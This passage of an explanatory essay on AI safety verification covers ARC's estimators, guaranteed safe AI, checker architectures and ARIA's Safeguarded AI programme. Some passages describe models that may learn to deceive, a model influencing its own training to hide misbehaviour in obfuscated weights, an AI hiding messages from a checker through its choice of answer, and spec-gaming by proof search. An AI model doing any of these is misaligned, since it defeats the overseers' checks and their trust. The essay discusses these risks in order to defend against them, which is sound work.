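The organisers then changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 neurons to make cumulant methods more competitive. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error of these methods grows at most like (L/n)^K, where L is the number of hidden layers, n is the number of neurons per layer and K is the order of the cumulants. L/n fell from 1/8 in Phase 1 to 1/64 in Phase 2, which makes the conjectured bound 512 times lower for third-order cumulants. Phase 2 closed to submissions on 17 October 2026, and a contestant's forum post says the winners will be announced on 15 November. The only public evidence about which approach works best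 is still from Phase 1, and it goes against the centre's expectation for deep networks.

### From random weights to trained ones

The centre compares its plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts with random weights, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training changes the weights, so that the estimator stays accurate. Nobody has yet worked out how to do this in general.

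Training can create dependencies that low-order cumulants miss. For example, suppose three values are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third is the product of the first two. Every pair is independent, so the means and covariances are the same as for three separate coin flips. Covariance propagation would therefore estimate a 1/8 chance that all three equal 1 and a 1/8 chance that all three equal −1, while the true chances are 1/4 and 0. If there are ten values and the last is the product of the other nine, which are independent, no cumulant below tenth order shows the connection.

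An estimator can't track every high-order cumulant, since a layer of 256 neurons has about 4.3 billion fourth-order combinations. The Alignment Research Center suggests giving the estimator "advice" about which few matter. Another idea is to describe the trained weights as a typical draw from a more structured random distribution, so that an average-case method would work again. In 2025 the centre reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training adjusts only the output weights.

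Even tiny trained networks can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that perform simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that the centre's researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters and failed. This doesn't show that an algorithm would fail too, because the estimator wouldn't need a human-readable explanation. But no such algorithm exists for these models, and the attempts to understand them give some idea of how difficult the inductive step could be.

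### Matolcsi's objections and real inputs

David Matolcsi, who has worked with the centre, criticised its plans in a 2025 series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. The posts cover finding explanations, estimating low probabilities, and trying to detect when a model produces a good-looking output for an unusual reason.

A language model succeeds partly because it has learned regularities in what people write and do, and nobody can deduce these facts about the world from the weights alone. The theorems for random networks avoid this difficulty by assuming normally distributed inputs, but no formula describes the distribution of a chatbot's inputs.

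*A Mike's-Eye View* accepts that someone has to measure some facts about the world, such as how often people ask for homework help. It proposes learning the input distribution from samples but analysing the model mechanistically, because training has optimised the model to look good and might have taught it to deceive, while the world has not been optimised in this way. For example, if the inputs follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, an analyst can estimate the mean from samples and then calculate the model's average output.

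This answer is weaker for rare failures. If a dangerous kind of input is too rare to appear in the sample, the analyst needs a model of the inputs that still assigns it the right probability. Attackers can also choose the inputs, so the analyst can't always treat the world as neutral, in contrast to a model that may deceive.

Matolcsi also doubts that the Alignment Research Center can find the explanations its estimators need. The centre replies with a version of the matching sampling principle in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and takes about as long, so finding the explanation would roughly double the compute needed for training. The centre also notes that Matolcsi wrote before much of its current research agenda, including the matching sampling principle, took shape.

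The newer work answers part of the criticism by giving the centre a measurable goal and a result for random networks, but it does not yet show how to find explanations for trained networks. *A Mike's-Eye View* concedes that the centre doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and warns that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Work on detecting outputs that look good for the wrong reason is mostly on hold, and nobody has stated the idea as a precise conjecture. Without such detection, even a perfect estimator could assign a low risk to a model that can fool the detector C.

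### Obfuscated weights

Cryptography suggests that finished weights may not be enough to estimate rare behaviour. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same length and behaviour. Under standard assumptions, a scrambled program that never misbehaves could also look the same to such an observer as one that misbehaves on a few secret inputs. A neural network can implement such programs.

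A sound verifier would probably run out of time on such a network and return "unknown". A heuristic estimator would treat the scrambled parts as unrelated and return a small probability, with no sign of a problem. There is no evidence that ordinary training produces weights like these, but an attacker or a capable model that can influence its own training might produce them.

The centre agrees that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, and proposes to follow the training process instead. As the model learns, the explaining algorithm would record each new structure before later changes could hide it. Wu and colleagues also expect that analysing trained or deliberately chosen weights will require access to the process that produced them. An outside auditor would therefore need a record of the whole training run, and a developer who starts from someone else's weights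 would also need the record of how those weights were trained.

The estimator also relies on the explanation being true. In a compact proof, a false explanation only weakens the bound, but the matching sampling principle has no such safeguard, because some true statements about the weights would take too much computation to check. For example, a training process might try many random networks and keep one whose average output is unusually high by chance. The explaining algorithm can detect this, but it can only report it. The Alignment Research Center considers a version in which the estimator could check such reports, but this would multiply its time limit by the number of weights.

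## From a proved property to a safe system

Suppose a car uses a network to read road signs, and a verifier has proved that the network still outputs "stop sign" when every pixel value in one photograph changes by up to 8/255. The proof would be a good result, since no tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition. But it would show only a small part of what is needed to establish that the car is safe.

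### What the stop sign proof leaves out

Fog changes pixels by more than the proof allows. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel value x with a light grey of 0.7:

x′ = (1 − t)x + 0.7t,

where t is the thickness of the fog. At t = 0.3, a black pixel rises from 0 to 0.21, or about 54 steps of 1/255, while the proof allows eight. A white sticker on the red part of the sign also breaks the limit, because it changes a few pixels almost completely.

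A verifier could probably handle the fog formula, because t is the only input once the photograph is fixed. But real fog thickens with distance and scatters light from headlights, so a proof about the formula might not hold in actual fog.

When the network labels the sign correctly, the car still has to brake in time. At 15 metres per second, a car that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 18.75 metres to stop. On a wet road, where it brakes at only 3 m/s², it needs 37.5 metres. The network then has to recognise the sign from twice as far away, where the sign fills a quarter as many pixels.

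Tambon and colleagues describe ISO/PAS 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards of this kind, which can arise without any fault in the program. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues add in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that few verification methods cover the processing of data before it reaches the model. If the car crops and resizes each camera picture, for example, a limit on changes to the network's inputs is not the same as a limit on changes to the camera's pixels.

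*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) lists three things a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to prove. The pixel proof has all three, but each is much narrower than a safe car requires.

| | Pixel proof | Safe car |
|---|---|---|
| System | The sign classifier | Camera, classifier, planner and brakes |
| Environment | Small changes to one photograph | Roads, weather and other drivers |
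| Property | The label stays the same | The car stops before the line |

### Defining "stop sign" and "harm"

Stop signs and cats in photographs have no mathematical definition. Seshia and colleagues raise the same problem for a module that has to tell people from other objects, and they suggest specifying the behavior of the whole vehicle instead. A requirement such as "keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to write down without referring to the classifier.

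This works less well for signs, because the rule "stop at every stop sign" still leaves "stop sign" undefined. Engineers could replace it with "stop at every position marked on this map", which is precise but omits temporary signs at roadworks.

"Harm" is harder still. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) calls it a vague predicate, meaning that people disagree about borderline cases. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a verifier would need a detailed model of what happens when people follow the advice. Proving only that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network.

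One option is to use a measurable proxy for harm, but a system that optimises against a proxy may find cases where it doesn't match the actual harm. Another is to learn the specification from human behaviour, but most kinds of data can't identify a single set of preferences, however much data there is. For example, a driver who stops at every stop sign may care about safety or about avoiding fines, and these motives would lead to different behaviour on an empty road with no police.

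Some specifications are easy to write. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of requiring that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials. Computer security has many such properties, which helps explain why formal methods have advanced further there than in perception.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues call a family of approaches with three components "guaranteed safe AI". A world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof or an upper bound on the probability of a violation.

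The paper grades each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives three of the levels for each.

| Component | Low level | Middle level | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Specification (0–7) | 2: plain language that a black-box AI system interprets | 4: logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
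| Verifier (0–10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever | 10: a sound bound on the failure probability, with a proof that people can read |

Dalrymple and colleagues consider a verifier strong enough only if it reaches level 8 or higher. Level 8 requires a known upper limit on how much a finite search has failed to cover.

The pixel proof arguably reaches level 9 for its verifier and level 5 for its world model. It reaches level 5 only because the property doesn't mention the world, so the proof holds whatever the world is like. A proof can therefore get high grades for these two components even if its specification covers almost nothing of interest.

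A world model can be wrong, and the paper gives a simple way to allow for this. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the specification holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A car that makes ten decisions a second takes 36,000 steps in an hour. If ε, the bound on the probability of failure at each step, is one in a million, the guaranteed probability of an hour without failure is only about 96.5%. To reach aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours, ε would have to be below about 3 × 10^(−14), which no practical amount of road testing could confirm.

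### Simple programs in place of networks

Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying ordinary code instead of the neural network. In their plan, AI first learns a task with a neural network, then turns what the network has learned into ordinary code with a machine-checkable proof that the code meets its specification. They argue that networks are better than other methods at learning, but that after training, ordinary code can run the same algorithm just as efficiently.

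People would keep control of the specification, and AI would help make it complete. AI could write the code and the proof, but not the program that checks the proof. That program can be very short, and one for the Metamath proof language has 300 lines of Python. Special hardware would run only code that has a valid proof, and a DNA synthesiser would not operate without one.

There is little evidence that AI can extract such programs. MIPS could turn only some small recurrent networks into Python, and it produced no proofs. Interpretability teams at two leading companies have since moved away from seeking complete explanations. Even if we had a readable program for recognising stop signs, we would still have no definition of a stop sign to check it against.

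The paper calls this approach the only path to controllable AI, based on an argument from Gödel's completeness theorem. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, some sequence of events violates it, and a capable adversary may find that sequence. The argument is sound for a fully described machine, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can find the proof, which may be astronomically long, as it may be for the networks that encode logic puzzles. It also doesn't cover anything missing from the description. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware.

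### Can anyone model the physical world?

Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the threats that matter most involve people, bodies and machines. One example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to rule out certain bugs in its onboard software but had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

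Dickson's main biological example is a machine that makes DNA only if it can prove the sequence harmless. Predicting precisely what a new virus does to a person would require simulating years in the life of a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell.

Nora Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a guarantee needs a model that is never wrong, but the model doesn't have to be exact. Engineers don't have to know how slippery the road is if they can safely assume that the brakes always slow the car by at least 3 m/s². For the virus, Ammann proposes checking each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus in, it can't infect anyone. Because the check is cautious, it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies.

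This is a better idea than simulating a body, but the smaller modelling problem it poses is also unsolved. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says the biology such proposals need is far beyond the state of the art. The check also covers only entry by a virus, and Dickson points out that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into a cell's DNA.

Seshia and colleagues warn that a model which allows for every behaviour in city traffic may produce so many false alarms that verification becomes useless. For example, if pedestrians in the model can jump in front of the car at any moment, no car can be proved safe above a very low speed.

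Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general defence. They argue that if AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, then it must be possible to model the world accurately enough to guard against those plans.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a guarantee has to rule out every plan that would work, and an attacker needs only one. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets people inspect those assumptions.

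Dickson also objects that advocates promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñe answers that the approach needs only a quantified limit on risk, and the definition in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* supports this reading. Tegmark and Omohundro's language is closer to the promise Dickson criticises.

It is also hard to know whether a proof describes the deployed system. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts formal proof as evidence in a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe, but asks how closely the verified model matches the implemented system and whether reviewers can trace the proof's assumptions. Ammann suggests using cryptographic authentication to tie a proof to a particular system. A signature can show that a car runs the verified network, but not that physical parts such as its brake pads are in good condition.

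### A small checker around an unverified model

Ammann's most practical reply is to leave the powerful model unverified and check what it proposes. In the black-box simplex architecture, an advanced controller normally runs the system, and a simple backup controller can always bring it back to safety from certain states. The checker only has to ensure that the system never leaves those states.

Take the car again, at 15 m/s and 21 metres from the stop line. The backup controller brakes at 6 m/s², so it needs 18.75 metres. The advanced controller proposes to hold its speed for another tenth of a second:

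1. After that step, the car would be 19.5 metres from the line. The backup could still stop it, so the checker allows the step.
2. The advanced controller proposes the same again, which would leave 18 metres. That is too short, so the checker refuses and hands over to the backup.
3. The backup brakes from 19.5 metres and stops the car 0.75 metres before the line.

The argument holds for any advanced controller, even a network with billions of weights. The checker uses only distance and speed, so a proof can cover every combination of the two. The proof assumes that the brakes respond immediately and that both measurements are correct.

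It also assumes that the car has information about the line. If the classifier misses the sign in fog, the checker will not intervene. A distance sensor can detect obstacles without a classifier, but a stop sign has to be identified from an image or a map, so part of the original problem remains.

An AI system may also try to get around the checker. If many answers satisfy the specification, the system could hide a message in its choice among them. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only valid one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical tasks have a single valid answer, so Ammann also allows a looser version that limits how much information the choice can carry.

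### Monitoring the assumptions

Seshia and colleagues recommend looking for assumptions that guarantee the property and that the system can check while it runs. For example, a car might monitor visibility and road grip, and slow down when either falls below the level assumed in the proof.

A commenter under Ammann's post objects that monitoring would be pointless if there were a real guarantee. But the guarantee is conditional: if the assumptions hold, the car stops in time. Monitoring addresses the "if". When the conditional proof is correct, the car can fail only if an assumption breaks and the monitor doesn't bring the car to safety, so

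P(failure) ≤ P(an assumption breaks and the monitor doesn't respond in time).

If an assumption breaks once in 1,000 hours and the monitor handles 99% of those cases, the bound on the failure rate is one in 100,000 hours. That may be a large improvement, but the rate is still 10,000 times the aviation target, and the 99% figure has to be estimated from tests. Some assumptions are also hard to monitor. A car can measure visibility, but it may not be able to distinguish a sticker that fools its classifier from any other part of the scene.

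Ammann thinks these methods suit fields with good scientific models, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but are unpromising for chatbots. Natural language, in Ammann's view, is too open a domain for a formal definition of safety.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of these ideas described here is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* lists the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. Its original aims were to show that frontier AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

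In late 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme and moved its £18 million to tooling. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced so quickly that improving the tools made more sense than training specialised AI systems to use them. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), says the programme also changed because international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Ammann now directs the programme, and Dalrymple is now its technical advisor.

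The programme runs until the end of 2027. It is building open-source software that teams of AI agents can use to write formal models, specifications and proofs, and its first applications are in cybersecurity. The revised plan still includes controllers that contain neural networks, along with the monitors and backups described above. Starting with software makes sense because its specifications are clearer and its behaviour is easier to model, but it also means the programme's early results will provide little evidence about guarantees for systems like the car.

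### Partial guarantees in aviation

Aviation shows how proofs can support part of a safety argument. Ammann cites HACMS, a US defence research programme that tested formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, on real systems, one of them a crewed helicopter. The components withstood sustained attacks by testers. The proofs covered the software and did not need to rule out a helicopter crash.

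Learned components fit less easily into aviation's rules. Tambon and colleagues identify DO-178C as the main document for certifying airborne software. It requires tests to exercise every condition that contributes to a decision in the code. A ReLU network meets this requirement easily, because the code that computes a ReLU has one decision, whether z is above zero, and two tests cover both outcomes. But those tests prove little, because everything the network has learned is in the weights.

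The US Federal Aviation Administration therefore introduced an alternative based on three "overarching properties", which Tambon and colleagues summarise:

- Intent: the defined behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
- Correctness: the implementation follows the defined behaviour under foreseeable conditions.
- Acceptability: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour doesn't require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

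Formal analysis contributes most to correctness. For example, the proofs about ACAS Xu establish that a network's advice obeys a written rule in every flight situation within a given range. They can't show that the rules are enough to ensure good collision avoidance, which is a matter of intent. Acceptability is hard to assess for a network because nobody can identify the weights that a given rule requires.

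In their 2021 review, Tambon and colleagues found that the overarching properties lacked a clear checklist and were not widely adopted. By then, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency had published a first concept paper on machine learning, which covered only its lowest level of application, and there was no standard specifically for certifying machine learning.

### What AI-written proofs change

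Proving software correct used to take so much expert labour that few projects attempted it. Tegmark and Omohundro call the work behind seL4 a gargantuan effort, and Ammann notes that proving has scaled badly with system size. AI can now do much of this work, and a small checker can catch its mistakes.

The need for proofs is also growing. According to Ammann's revised plan, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would take a person an estimated two to 17 weeks. People can't review code carefully at that rate, so a proof may be the only thorough check the code gets.

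When proofs are easy to produce, the specification matters more. As Ammann puts it, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Suppose someone asks for a proof that "whenever the car detects a stop sign, it stops". A program that never detects a stop sign satisfies this specification, and so does one that never lets the car move. An AI system that searches for any program with a valid proof may well return one of these, and the checker would accept it.

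AI can help here too, by finding cases where two candidate specifications disagree or where a program meets the specification in an unwanted way. Such a search would quickly find both of the useless cars. People still have to decide which behaviour they want, and they can only correct the gaps they know about. Dickson's prediction that AI would help more with proving than with modelling the world is still plausible, though it dates from 2024 and ARIA changed its plans because AI had advanced faster than expected.

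AI also can't shorten a proof that has no short version. It can speed up the search by finding good intermediate steps. If a proof has 40 steps with two options at each, there are about 1.1 trillion candidates. An intermediate step that splits the proof into two independent halves of 20 steps reduces that to about 2.1 million. But if the shortest proof has a trillion separate cases, the AI has to write and the checker has to verify every one.

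Tegmark and Omohundro point out that it is often better to create code and its proof together. If a program is hard to prove correct, an AI system can often rewrite it until a short proof exists. Trained networks are harder to change in this way, because retraining them for easier proofs has so far reduced their accuracy. In the car, AI could write the braking checker and prove it correct today, since the checker needs only a few lines of arithmetic, but the classifier that has to find the sign in the fog would remain unproved.
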